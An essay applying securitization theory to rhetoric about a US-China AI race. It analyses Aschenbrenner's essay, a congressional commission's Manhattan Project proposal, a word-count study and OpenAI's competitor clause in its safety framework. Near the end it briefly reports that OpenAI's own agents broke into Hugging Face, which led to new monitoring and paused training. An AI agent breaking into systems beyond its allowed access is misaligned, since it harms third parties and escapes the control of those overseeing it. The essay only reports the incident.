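# Securitization theory and the rhetoric of the AI race

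## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory concerns how an issue becomes a matter of security. It comes from security studies, the part of international relations that deals with war, threats and defence. Its founders, who worked in Copenhagen in the last years of the Cold War and the decade after it, hold that the change happens through speech and acceptance. Someone with authority declares that a development threatens the survival of something valuable, and if the right people accept the declaration, steps that the ordinary rules would forbid become permissible. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) lists applications to migration, HIV/AIDS, transnational crime and the rights of minorities. The theory applies equally to race rhetoric in AI, meaning public claims that a rival's AI progress is so dangerous that one's own side must go faster or drop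 restraints.

Securitization theory is about what a claim does beyond predicting something. Consider the claim that a rival is about to overtake our country in AI, and that if we stop to test our own systems first, we will lose our independence. Part of this claim is a forecast. An engineer could make it over lunch with little consequence. But suppose a head of government makes it to legislators debating a testing law, who came to decide how much testing is worth the expense and delay. If they accept the claim's framing, they are deciding whether their country stays independent, and testing has become an obstacle. The speaker has also asked them for permission to set the tests aside.

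### Where the theory came from

For most of the Cold War, security scholars studied armies and the use of force. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) associate this work with the realist school of international relations and its assumption that certain things are threatening in themselves and call for a forceful response. During the 1980s, other scholars wanted to widen the field to include poverty, human rights and the environment. Ole Wæver, a researcher at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, thought both camps had left out a step in their reasoning. He set out his objection in a 1989 working paper and then in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the essay that made the term familiar.

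Wæver complained that the wideners set no limit on what counted as a security issue. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, had tied security to four human needs, which were survival, development, freedom and identity. On that definition almost anything bad is a security problem, so the word no longer distinguishes one kind of problem from another. Wæver also doubted two premises that the wideners shared with the traditionalists they were attacking. Both sides assumed that security is a condition that exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

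Wæver looked for what was particular to security in its oldest case, war between states. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had described war as a contest in which each side tries to force its will on the other, so each has reason to use everything it has. A government enters a war for political reasons, but once in, it must fight by the logic of war or lose what it is fighting for. Wæver argued that the military part of this is an accident of history, and that what matters is the structure, an ultimate test on which everything else depends. A security problem in this sense is one that can "alter the premises for all other questions", because a state that fails the test will no longer be there to settle its other questions for itself. People can give an economic, political or environmental issue the same structure.

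Wæver's criterion was wider than the traditionalists' and narrower than the wideners'. He treated security as a way of handling an issue, and any issue could be handled that way, though most are not. He then wrote *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the fullest statement of the theory, with Jaap de Wilde and Barry Buzan, who had already divided the field into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. Both critics and followers call the group the Copenhagen School.

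A realist decides whether something is a security issue by examining the thing itself, such as the number of missiles or the hostility of a neighbour. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde of the Copenhagen School took a new approach, examining what people say about the thing and whether others go along. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online introduction to the theory, illustrates this by comparing road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill far more people each year, yet most societies accept these deaths as a fact of life, while governments since September 2001 have invoked terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. One can defend the difference, since terrorists have intentions and car crashes do not, but the defence requires an argument beyond the death toll.

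### Speech acts

Wæver's proposed mechanism comes from the philosophy of language. In the lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying so. Wæver's other examples are betting and naming a ship.

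Whether a promise succeeds depends on the circumstances, as does the naming of a ship. A passer-by who shouts a name at a ship, for example, has not named it. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, explains this in Austin's terms. Performative utterances have "felicity conditions" where ordinary statements have truth conditions, so a speech act may succeed even though the words that go with it are false.

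Austin also distinguished three acts within a single utterance, which Baele and Thomson explain in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*. The locutionary act is the words and their meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is the effect on the listeners, such as fear or agreement. In the race claim above, the locutionary act is a statement about a rival and about tests, and the illocutionary act is a warning joined to a demand for freedom to act. The perlocutionary act is any effect on the legislators, such as taking fright and voting the law down.

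Wæver applied this to the word "security". He argued that when a representative of the state calls something a security problem, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will stop it. He quoted Thomas Hobbes to show how old this reasoning is. Hobbes held that whoever has the right to the end, the peace and defence of all, also has the right to the means and is the judge of what the means are. Wæver thought this was why those in power could so easily use the security label for their own purposes.

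Declaring a matter one of survival is risky, though, and Wæver compared it to raising a bet. A government that does so admits that it cannot cope by its usual methods, and if the declaration fails, it has put its own standing in question. Wæver remarks that small states often avoid calling an inconvenience a security problem when they could do nothing about it anyway, and gives Finland's dealings with the Soviet Union as an example.

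### The parts of a securitization

By 1998 the Copenhagen School had sorted the process into parts, and these are the terms that analysts now use.

The securitizing actor is whoever makes the claim. In 1995 Wæver had in mind state elites, who speak in an official voice. The 1998 book extends the role to bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, which matters for AI because companies and their executives also speak. The threat is whatever the actor presents as the danger. Some authors call it the "referent subject", which is easily confused with the next term, "referent object". In the classic cases the threat is an adversary trying to impose something. Wæver was uneasy about treating pollution as a security issue partly because nobody intends it. That concern doesn't apply to race claims, which always involve a rival.

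The referent object is what the actor says needs saving, and it must have a plausible claim to a right to survive. It is usually the state, but it can also be a whole economy, a national or religious community, a form of government, the planet's climate or a single species. The choice matters because an actor who wants to save a nation and an actor who wants to save humanity may ask for opposite things in response to the same technology.

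Extraordinary measures are the steps the actor seeks permission to take. They lie outside normal politics, which means open debate, bargaining, law and routine review, though critics question whether anyone can draw that line cleanly. The measures depend on the threat, so a danger to trade suggests tariffs and an invasion suggests mobilization. Wæver adds that the actor needs the means to act on its words. A government facing a foreign army needs troops, and one facing unrest needs police who will act and enough legitimacy to use them without making matters worse.

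The last element is the audience, whose acceptance the actor needs. It may be the general public or a much smaller circle of political, military or economic leaders. One of the most disputed points in the literature is how an observer can tell that an audience has accepted a claim.

### From a move to a securitization

An actor makes a securitizing move by presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures. The move becomes a securitization only if the relevant audience accepts it. *Securitisation Theory*, a student introduction from E-International Relations, explains that a move the audience rejects remains only a move. This distinction was sharper in the 1998 book than in Wæver's 1995 essay. McDonald observes that the essay emphasized the utterance, while the book gave more weight to the audience's consent. Stritzel thinks the two versions never quite fitted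 together, and he notes that a single page of the book describes securitization both as an utterance and as a process of building a shared understanding. The later version is more useful for studying real claims because it allows for failure.

The Copenhagen School also placed issues on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. Governments leave non-politicized issues alone, and nobody debates them in public. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so they require decisions and money, people argue about them, and the usual procedures apply. Securitized issues are those the participants treat as too urgent for those procedures. An issue can move in either direction, and moving back from the securitized end is called desecuritization. For example, the testing of AI systems is non-politicized while only engineers care about it. It becomes politicized when there is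 a bill and a committee hearing, and securitized when legislators agree that the country cannot wait for a hearing.

Wæver's illustration is Eastern Europe under communism, where a security claim worked for decades and then stopped working. Governments tied "order" to the survival of the system. They could treat a strike, a church group or too much contact with the West as a threat to the state, and would then feel free to use any means against it, including Soviet tanks as a last resort. People who wanted change had to keep their demands below the point at which the authorities would declare a threat. Western governments that pursued détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, tried to raise that point by negotiation, so that trade, travel and talk about human rights could be treated as ordinary business.

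In 1989 the speech act failed. Economies had long been doing badly and the regimes had long lacked legitimacy, but Wæver thinks neither fact is enough to explain such a sudden collapse. He points to a change within the ruling elite. In earlier crises a new leader had called for order to be restored, and the party had followed. This time nobody wanted to make the call. The elite was therefore the audience that mattered, and its members no longer believed in the performance. Wæver offers this interpretation after the event and admits that the collapse surprised him too, although earlier in 1989 he had written that a speech act is interesting because it might fail.

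### What helps a move succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three facilitating conditions, which Stritzel quotes and traces to Austin's felicity conditions. These conditions make acceptance more likely but do not guarantee it.

One factor is the form of the statement. A securitizing move follows what the Copenhagen School calls a grammar, asserting that survival is at stake, that the matter comes before all others, and that there is no time to lose. The race claim contains all three elements. "We should invest more in AI because our competitors do" contains none of them and is an ordinary argument about budgets.

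The speaker's position also matters, because some people are better placed than others to define what is dangerous. A president or head of intelligence has secret information, or is at least assumed to, and speaks to an audience used to deferring on such matters. The same words are less persuasive from a blogger. Features of the alleged threat can also help or hinder the speaker. McDonald describes this condition as a matter of historical resonance: people more easily believe in a danger that resembles one they remember. For example, a claim that another state is a threat is more believable if the country has nearly gone to war with that state than if the two are allies.

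McDonald considers the conditions for successful securitization so underdeveloped that they hardly belong to the theory, and they do not explain why one well-placed speaker persuades and another fails. Stritzel sees a deeper problem in requiring speakers to have authority beforehand if, as Wæver sometimes suggests, the utterance creates its own authority. He would drop the idea of a self-sufficient utterance and study the setting from which speakers draw their power.

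### Whether the threat is real

The Copenhagen School claims only that being dangerous differs from being treated as a matter of security, and that the first does not automatically lead to the second. An audience may reject a well-founded warning because the wrong person gave it, or accept a baseless one. The theory is often misread as saying that threats are inventions. But Wæver notes that speakers often use the language of security where survival "is not actually threatened", which implies that it sometimes is. The condition about features of the threat also counts against this reading, because it means that facts about the world help determine what audiences will accept.

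Wæver would prefer fewer issues at the securitized end of the scale, because he thinks emergency treatment closes off debate and strengthens whoever is already in charge. This is a judgement about how to deal with dangers, and McDonald points out that even in his early work Wæver did not rule out that securitizing a particular issue might do good. Some critics use his concepts to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that climate change is so grave that governments ought to securitize it, since nothing else will mobilize enough resources in time. Someone who believes that a rival is close to a decisive lead in AI can likewise agree with the theory's description of the race claim and still urge the legislature to accept the claim.

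## When a claim about a rival's AI is a securitizing move

American executives, officials and lobbyists often talk about a race with China, and most of this talk is ordinary business or politics. A chief executive who tells investors that the company is ahead of its Chinese competitors is boasting. A trade association that asks for cheaper electricity because Chinese firms have it is lobbying, and a government that subsidizes chip factories because another government does is practising industrial policy. If every mention of China counted as a securitizing move, the term would become as empty as Wæver thought the wideners had made "security".

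A claim about a rival's AI is a securitizing move when the speaker names a threat to the survival of something, a point of no return after which action will come too late, and a rule that must give way. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) takes a similar list from the Copenhagen School, but its second item is urgency. A point of no return is a stricter test. Almost everyone who wants money from a legislature wants it soon, but few claim that a year's delay would do irreparable damage.

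A claim that lacks one of these parts leaves its listeners with other options. If the speaker names no rule to break, they can respond by spending more money or doing nothing. If there is no point of no return, they have time to hold a hearing. If survival is not at stake, they can weigh what the speaker wants against other things they value. A claim with all three parts gives them a reason to act without weighing the alternatives. The test covers only what the speaker claims and asks for, not whether the threat is real or the speaker believes in it.

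### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to do AI research themselves. He expected this to speed up progress sharply, in what he called an intelligence explosion, and to end in superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person.

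The essay passes the test on all three questions. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", a line quoted in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer. His point of no return is the intelligence explosion. He thought superintelligence would give its owner an advantage that even nuclear deterrence could not offset, so a country that came second could not recover. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal the trained model just before the explosion began.

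In Aschenbrenner's argument, the ordinary rule that private companies develop technology on commercial terms and at their own pace must give way. He expected the government to take over AI development in a national programme he called the Project, and he wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply. He dismissed a pause in development in a few words, as clearly not the way.

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave room to spend perhaps six extra months making superintelligence safe, and that a lead of one or two months would not. He did not ask anyone to abandon safety work, but his argument makes safety depend on winning, so anyone who proposes to slow down before the lead is secure becomes a danger to the nation. This is a securitizing move even if he was right about the technology, and some readers who disliked his essay's tone accepted most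 of its forecast.

By one critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. He used "existential" seven times, three of them to describe an "existential race" with China and only one to refer unambiguously to the danger that AI itself poses to humanity. The counts fit his claim that the United States and the free world it leads are what need saving. His critics cared about this choice because the political scientist Nathan Sears had argued that appeals to the nation tend to defeat appeals to humanity.

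### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

Five months later, a much more official body made a similar demand. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

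They proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also proposed that the secretary of defense give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority under a system that obliges suppliers to fill certain government orders ahead of others. A chip maker would have to fill a DX-rated order before other customers' earlier orders. The two steps would set aside ordinary rules about budgets and commercial contracts, though a law Congress passed long ago already permits such ratings.

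The recommendation is weaker on the other two questions. It does not claim that the United States will cease to exist, or cease to be free, if China reaches AGI first. In the report's introduction, the commissioners do describe a China that wants to displace the United States as the leading power, under a leader whom nobody could dissuade from risking "a catastrophic conflict", but they mention AI only once, in a list of industries that includes aviation, batteries and robotics. The word "racing" implies a finish line, yet the recommendation does not explain what would happen to the country that came second. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology.

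Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, came a little closer to naming a point of no return. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a general remark about history, much weaker than a claim that a loss would be permanent.

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy, and it began in fear that Germany would build them first. Readers who know this can infer an enemy and a deadline from the comparison, which are part of what the wording lacks. Resemblance to a remembered danger is also one of the conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. But the commissioners could truthfully deny having claimed that there was an enemy or a deadline, and people also use the comparison for any large, well-funded programme.

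The commissioners also worked through normal politics, asking a legislature to pass laws and approve spending. They held six public hearings in preparing the report, heard 59 expert witnesses, and addressed 32 recommendations to Congress. Their second key recommendation, directly after the race to AGI, was to end a customs exemption for parcels worth less than $800. The AGI recommendation therefore meets half of the test for a securitizing move, because it names rules that should give way but makes the survival claim only by analogy.

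### Claims that fail the test

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after a scandal over the misuse of his users' data. Transformer reports that he told senators Chinese technology companies posed "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American firms "fall behind". Although he used the word "threat" and wanted to avoid regulation, he said the country stood to lose a commercial lead, and firms that fall behind can catch up. Senators could weigh that loss against their constituents' privacy, as they would with any industry that asked for lighter regulation.

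The language of war does not always make a claim a securitizing move. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said "We are at war with China" and added that the two countries were in an AI arms race. He was speaking to Wall Street analysts, who have no power to suspend rules, and he did not ask them to. His remark works better as a reason to expect strong sales from Palantir, which sells software to armed forces.

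In December 2024, a month after the commission's report, a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives issued its own report on AI, which offers a useful contrast. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report as focused on a global race for leadership in innovation, but the task force treated leadership as one aim to balance against others. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024), its members offered more than 150 findings and recommendations, and they wanted the government both to adopt AI and to set guardrails that protect Americans.

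### Counting words in 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to a larger set of 25 American texts from government institutions, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

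Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the code for risk 1,135 times across the whole set and the code for threat 383 times. "Regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" overlapped with "adversary" 18 times. They concluded that American officials talk about AI and security in two distinct ways, one about an enemy and the other about dangers to manage.

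They illustrate the difference with two official documents. One is from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was created to advise the president and Congress. They list it as the commission's 2019 interim report and count 696 references to China in it. The other is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.

| Share of all codes in the document | National Security Commission on AI | Biden's 2023 order |
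|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The gap is large, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour a plain explanation, that institutions write in line with their mandates. A commission on national security will discuss armed forces, and an executive order will be full of regulatory instructions because its purpose is to direct agencies. The two documents also came out under different presidents, and the researchers considered whether party explains the pattern. Most of the threat-oriented texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-oriented ones from Biden's, but the researchers call this evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI does not fit.

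Even a perfect count would not show whether a claim is a securitizing move. Someone has to read the claim and see what it is used to argue. An author can refer to China 696 times while arguing that the United States should cooperate with it, and a single sentence in a document's operative part can set aside a law. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. He uses the word "risk", but he describes China as an enemy that will win unless the West does, and he uses this to argue against precaution.

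Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also selected the documents themselves, and they report no check on whether a second reader would have labelled the passages the same way. They class the 22-word statement of the Center for AI Safety as threat-based because its signatories compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Of the three questions above, that statement meets only the one about survival. It contains no deadline, and its signatories asked for the risk to be treated as a "global priority" without naming a rule that should give way. The study is good evidence that there are two vocabularies and that institutions differ in which they prefer, but it does not measure how many of the 25 texts ask their readers to suspend a rule.

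### Threat, risk and normal politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sort the texts by what they call grammars, adapting a scheme that Mark Rhinard and colleagues devised for climate adaptation policy.

| Grammar | How the speaker describes the problem | What the speaker wants | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Defence against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy |
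| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution, such as safety margins |
| Normal politics | Something governable, like other policy questions | The greatest overall benefit | Trade-offs against other goods |

The middle grammar is "riskification," a term Olaf Corry introduced in a 2012 article on climate politics. It means treating a danger as a risk to manage through lasting precaution, instead of as an enemy to defeat through emergency action. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize it, officials no longer need to claim that survival is at stake, and security becomes one concern among others, including social and economic ones. Long-term planning replaces the emergency because nobody expects to eliminate the risk altogether.

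The same worry about AI can take any of the three forms. Suppose a new model might help someone design a dangerous virus. An official using the threat grammar says that a rival state is about to use such a model against the country, so the country must build its own first and test it later. Of the three forms, only this one gives the speaker a reason to want safety review out of the way. An official using the risk grammar says that any such model could fall into the wrong hands, so developers should restrict what it can do in biology and keep checking it for as long as it is in use. In normal politics, legislators ask how much the restrictions would hinder medical research and settle on a compromise.

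Biden's order shows how hard the lower boundary is to draw. It required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the order as mainly risk-based, yet they observe that drug makers and aircraft builders accept requirements of this kind as routine. They place the upper boundary at a regime in which the government, or an international agency, registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of ability. They think such a regime would probably need a successful securitization first. At the other end, they found two texts with no security grammar, including a September 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, about using AI for sustainable development.

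Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to speak of risk rather than threat, because governments can manage a risk together without naming each other as enemies. They concede that riskification can make insecurity feel permanent, spread it thinly through everyday life, and encourage people to police themselves. A believer in the race would object more directly that if a hostile government really is about to gain a decisive lead, patient risk management is the wrong tool. This objection depends on evidence about the rival, which people have disputed for as long as they have talked about an AI race.

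### Where the race story came from

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from about 2017. That year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer reports that American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS declared in a sponsored magazine article that the contest would matter at least as much as the space race. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Seven years later, the commission proposed that the United States build the kind of project Altman had attributed to China.

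The language became harsher in 2018. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 publications and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article from October of that year. The paper distinguishes talk of a "race" or "competition", which is compatible with ordinary rivalry, from talk of an "arms race" or a "cold war", which presents the other state as a threat that calls for exceptional measures. The harsher terms are a useful warning sign, although Sankar's remark to the analysts shows that a speaker can use them without asking for anything.

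In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Several of those who spread the story profited from it. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Transformer notes that in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI a deal worth $249 million. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, argues that the arms-race framing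 also shields those companies from critics who call for restraint. The campaign has since reached the wider public. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* relays a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

A financial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false. He and Heeks found that even some critics of the cold war story think its proponents partly believe it. They also give the case for treating AI as a serious security matter: most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to keep within borders than missiles, and both governments are investing in military applications. One author in their review warns that the United States could take its superiority for granted, as the Royal Navy did when the aircraft carrier arrived.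 Critics point to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on estimates of Soviet strength that proved fictional.

Commercial interests also lead companies to different positions. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted tighter controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Both appealed to the same race but drew opposite conclusions. The test therefore has to ask which rule a speaker wants to set aside, because an appeal to the race does not settle that. Transformer discloses a stake of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for think tanks and fellowships that helped shape Biden's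 policy on China.

### Race rhetoric and racial images of China

*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) argues that rhetoric about the AI race also draws on much older fears. The title adapts "Yellow Peril", the European and American fantasy of invasion or domination by people from Asia. McInerney used daily alerts to collect English-language news about US-China competition in 2022 and 2023, then closely analysed the language of the relevant articles.

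Commentators often describe the AI race as a clash between civilizations. A correspondent for the National Security Commission on AI, for example, attributed China's supposed advantage to Confucius and to its citizens' "docility" in accepting government control. An American general credited his country's restraint in military AI to its "Judeo-Christian" foundations. Other commentators portray Chinese competitors as devious or robotic, much as Americans portrayed the Japanese in the 1980s.

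If this is right, it helps explain why some claims about the AI race persuade people without much evidence. A government can change its policy or sign a treaty, but a civilization that is hostile by nature will always be a threat. An audience that already sees China as such a civilization will accept that survival is at stake before anyone has shown what a particular Chinese AI system can do, and will see compromise as pointless.

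McInerney points to the harm to people who have nothing to do with the Chinese state. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. A magazine investigation found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. According to He and Heeks, the campaign made Chinese-American scientists afraid, and some considered leaving the country or stopped applying for federal grants.

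The argument has limits. McInerney chose articles for their relevance, so they show that racial images occur in coverage of the AI race but not how common they are. Critics can also accuse the Chinese government of something without saying anything about Chinese people, and McInerney accepts that criticism of the Communist Party's authoritarian rule is legitimate. The commission's 2024 report consists mostly of such criticism, including complaints about Xi Jinping's purges, subsidies and coast guard, and it counts the people of Hong Kong among the victims. Arms-race rhetoric can also be exaggerated for other reasons, as when American officials overstated the Soviet Union's bombers and missiles without using images of Asia.

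The comparison with Japan is harder to answer. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and a military ally, and Americans still described its car industry as a danger to their way of life. In 1982 two Detroit car workers blamed Vincent Chin, a Chinese-American draftsman, for the loss of American jobs and beat him to death. Speakers who mean only the Chinese government can make this clear by citing its actions, such as a weapons programme or a theft of trade secrets. Remarks about Confucius or docility add nothing to that evidence, and they cast suspicion on people who have no part in those actions.

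## What race rhetoric asks to suspend

People who invoke the AI race want very different rules suspended. Some want a law repealed or a test cut short, while others want the government to build AI itself or researchers to stop publishing. The Copenhagen School would call any of these an extraordinary measure if it lies outside normal politics, but that leaves open how an observer can tell whether it does.

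### A baseline and a counterfactual

Two phrases from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, both quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, give a workable definition of an extraordinary measure. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that a successful securitizing actor breaks free of rules it "would otherwise be bound by", and that the threat must gain enough resonance to justify emergency measures or other steps "that would not have been possible" without it. A measure is therefore extraordinary when it sets aside a rule that applied before anyone claimed there was a threat, and would not have passed without that claim.

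Suppose a legislature exempts AI data centers from environmental permits after hearing that China will otherwise win the AI race. The permit law is the normal rule, and the exemption suspends it. If the legislature had also exempted pipelines and car factories a year earlier, when nobody mentioned China, the data center exemption would probably have passed anyway. If it had refused every such request for twenty years, the claim about China probably made the difference.

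No one can observe what a legislature would have done if it had not heard the race claim, so any answer is an estimate. The best evidence is what the same legislators wanted earlier, what reasons they gave, and how they treated similar requests that did not mention a rival.

### Four kinds of measure

The most familiar request is to remove rules or block new ones. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, including its requirement that developers of the largest models report their test results to the government. Three days later he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told agencies to undo conflicting measures they had taken under Biden's order. The repeal would very likely have happened without any talk of a race. Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that Biden's order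 held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and new presidents routinely cancel their predecessors' orders. Efforts to block state AI laws are another example of this request.

A second request is that developers shorten or waive their own safety review. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back models it could not make adequately safe, citing its competitors' conduct. In cases like this, the rival is usually another AI company, which may be based in the same city.

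Others want a state-led crash program or emergency powers. In November 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Of the four kinds of request, this would probably be the hardest to pass without a rival to point to. Congress's best-known precedents, the original Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, were both efforts to beat a rival.

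The remaining kind of measure is secrecy. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies should guard their methods and trained models against Chinese spies much as a state guards its military secrets. Companies already keep trade secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to redact its published safety results to protect intellectual property or safety, whether or not there is a foreign threat. A race claim adds state secrecy to this corporate secrecy. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that corporate secrecy hides how developers build a system while military classification hides how armed forces use it, so nobody independent can check either. Secrecy therefore makes the other measures harder to judge.

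In the theory's classic cases, the state ends up with more power. Communist governments could send in tanks, and governments after September 2001 could watch their citizens more closely. Crash programs and classification fit this pattern, but much AI race rhetoric asks the state to regulate less, or a company to restrain itself less, and the party that breaks free of the rules is often a private firm. The theory can still cover these cases, because its definition applies to whoever escapes the rules, not only to the state. An emergency power is visible, and its opponents can demand that it end on a certain date. When a rule is repealed, its absence becomes the new baseline after a year or two, and those who want it back must win a new vote.

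### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. These frameworks are the main baseline for safety review inside the two companies, and they are largely voluntary. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. But part of the baseline is turning into law. OpenAI also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on the Preparedness Framework, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice.

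OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches "High" could make an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" could open an unprecedented route to such harm. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

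OpenAI then provides for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

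The reasoning is that safeguards at one company matter less once a rival offers the same dangerous help to anyone who asks. OpenAI wrote the last condition to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work between two companies with the same clause, since neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But the minimum depends on the least careful developer in the field. If that developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, and only the condition about overall risk still constrains OpenAI. OpenAI also judges whether it meets that condition. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, makes a recommendation, but the leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the leadership's decision.

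Rivals' conduct can also affect the advisory group's assessment of any High or Critical model, because the group weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what competitors have already released. OpenAI does not require public acknowledgement of this factor, though it may intend the three conditions to apply to it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause when OpenAI published it. The same article says OpenAI made voluntary its previously required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and mentioned no rival, so it could evidently drop a safety requirement without any race claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4,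 before the competitor clause existed.

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the rule about Critical models for the first time. In July its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework and introducing monitoring that added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that this called for stronger safeguards. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described pausing internal training, holding back a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It acknowledged that these steps slow its releases.

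This is OpenAI's own account, and the company acted after an embarrassing accident. Still, it is evidence that competition does not always push review aside, because OpenAI chose more review even though it had a clause that might have let it argue for less.

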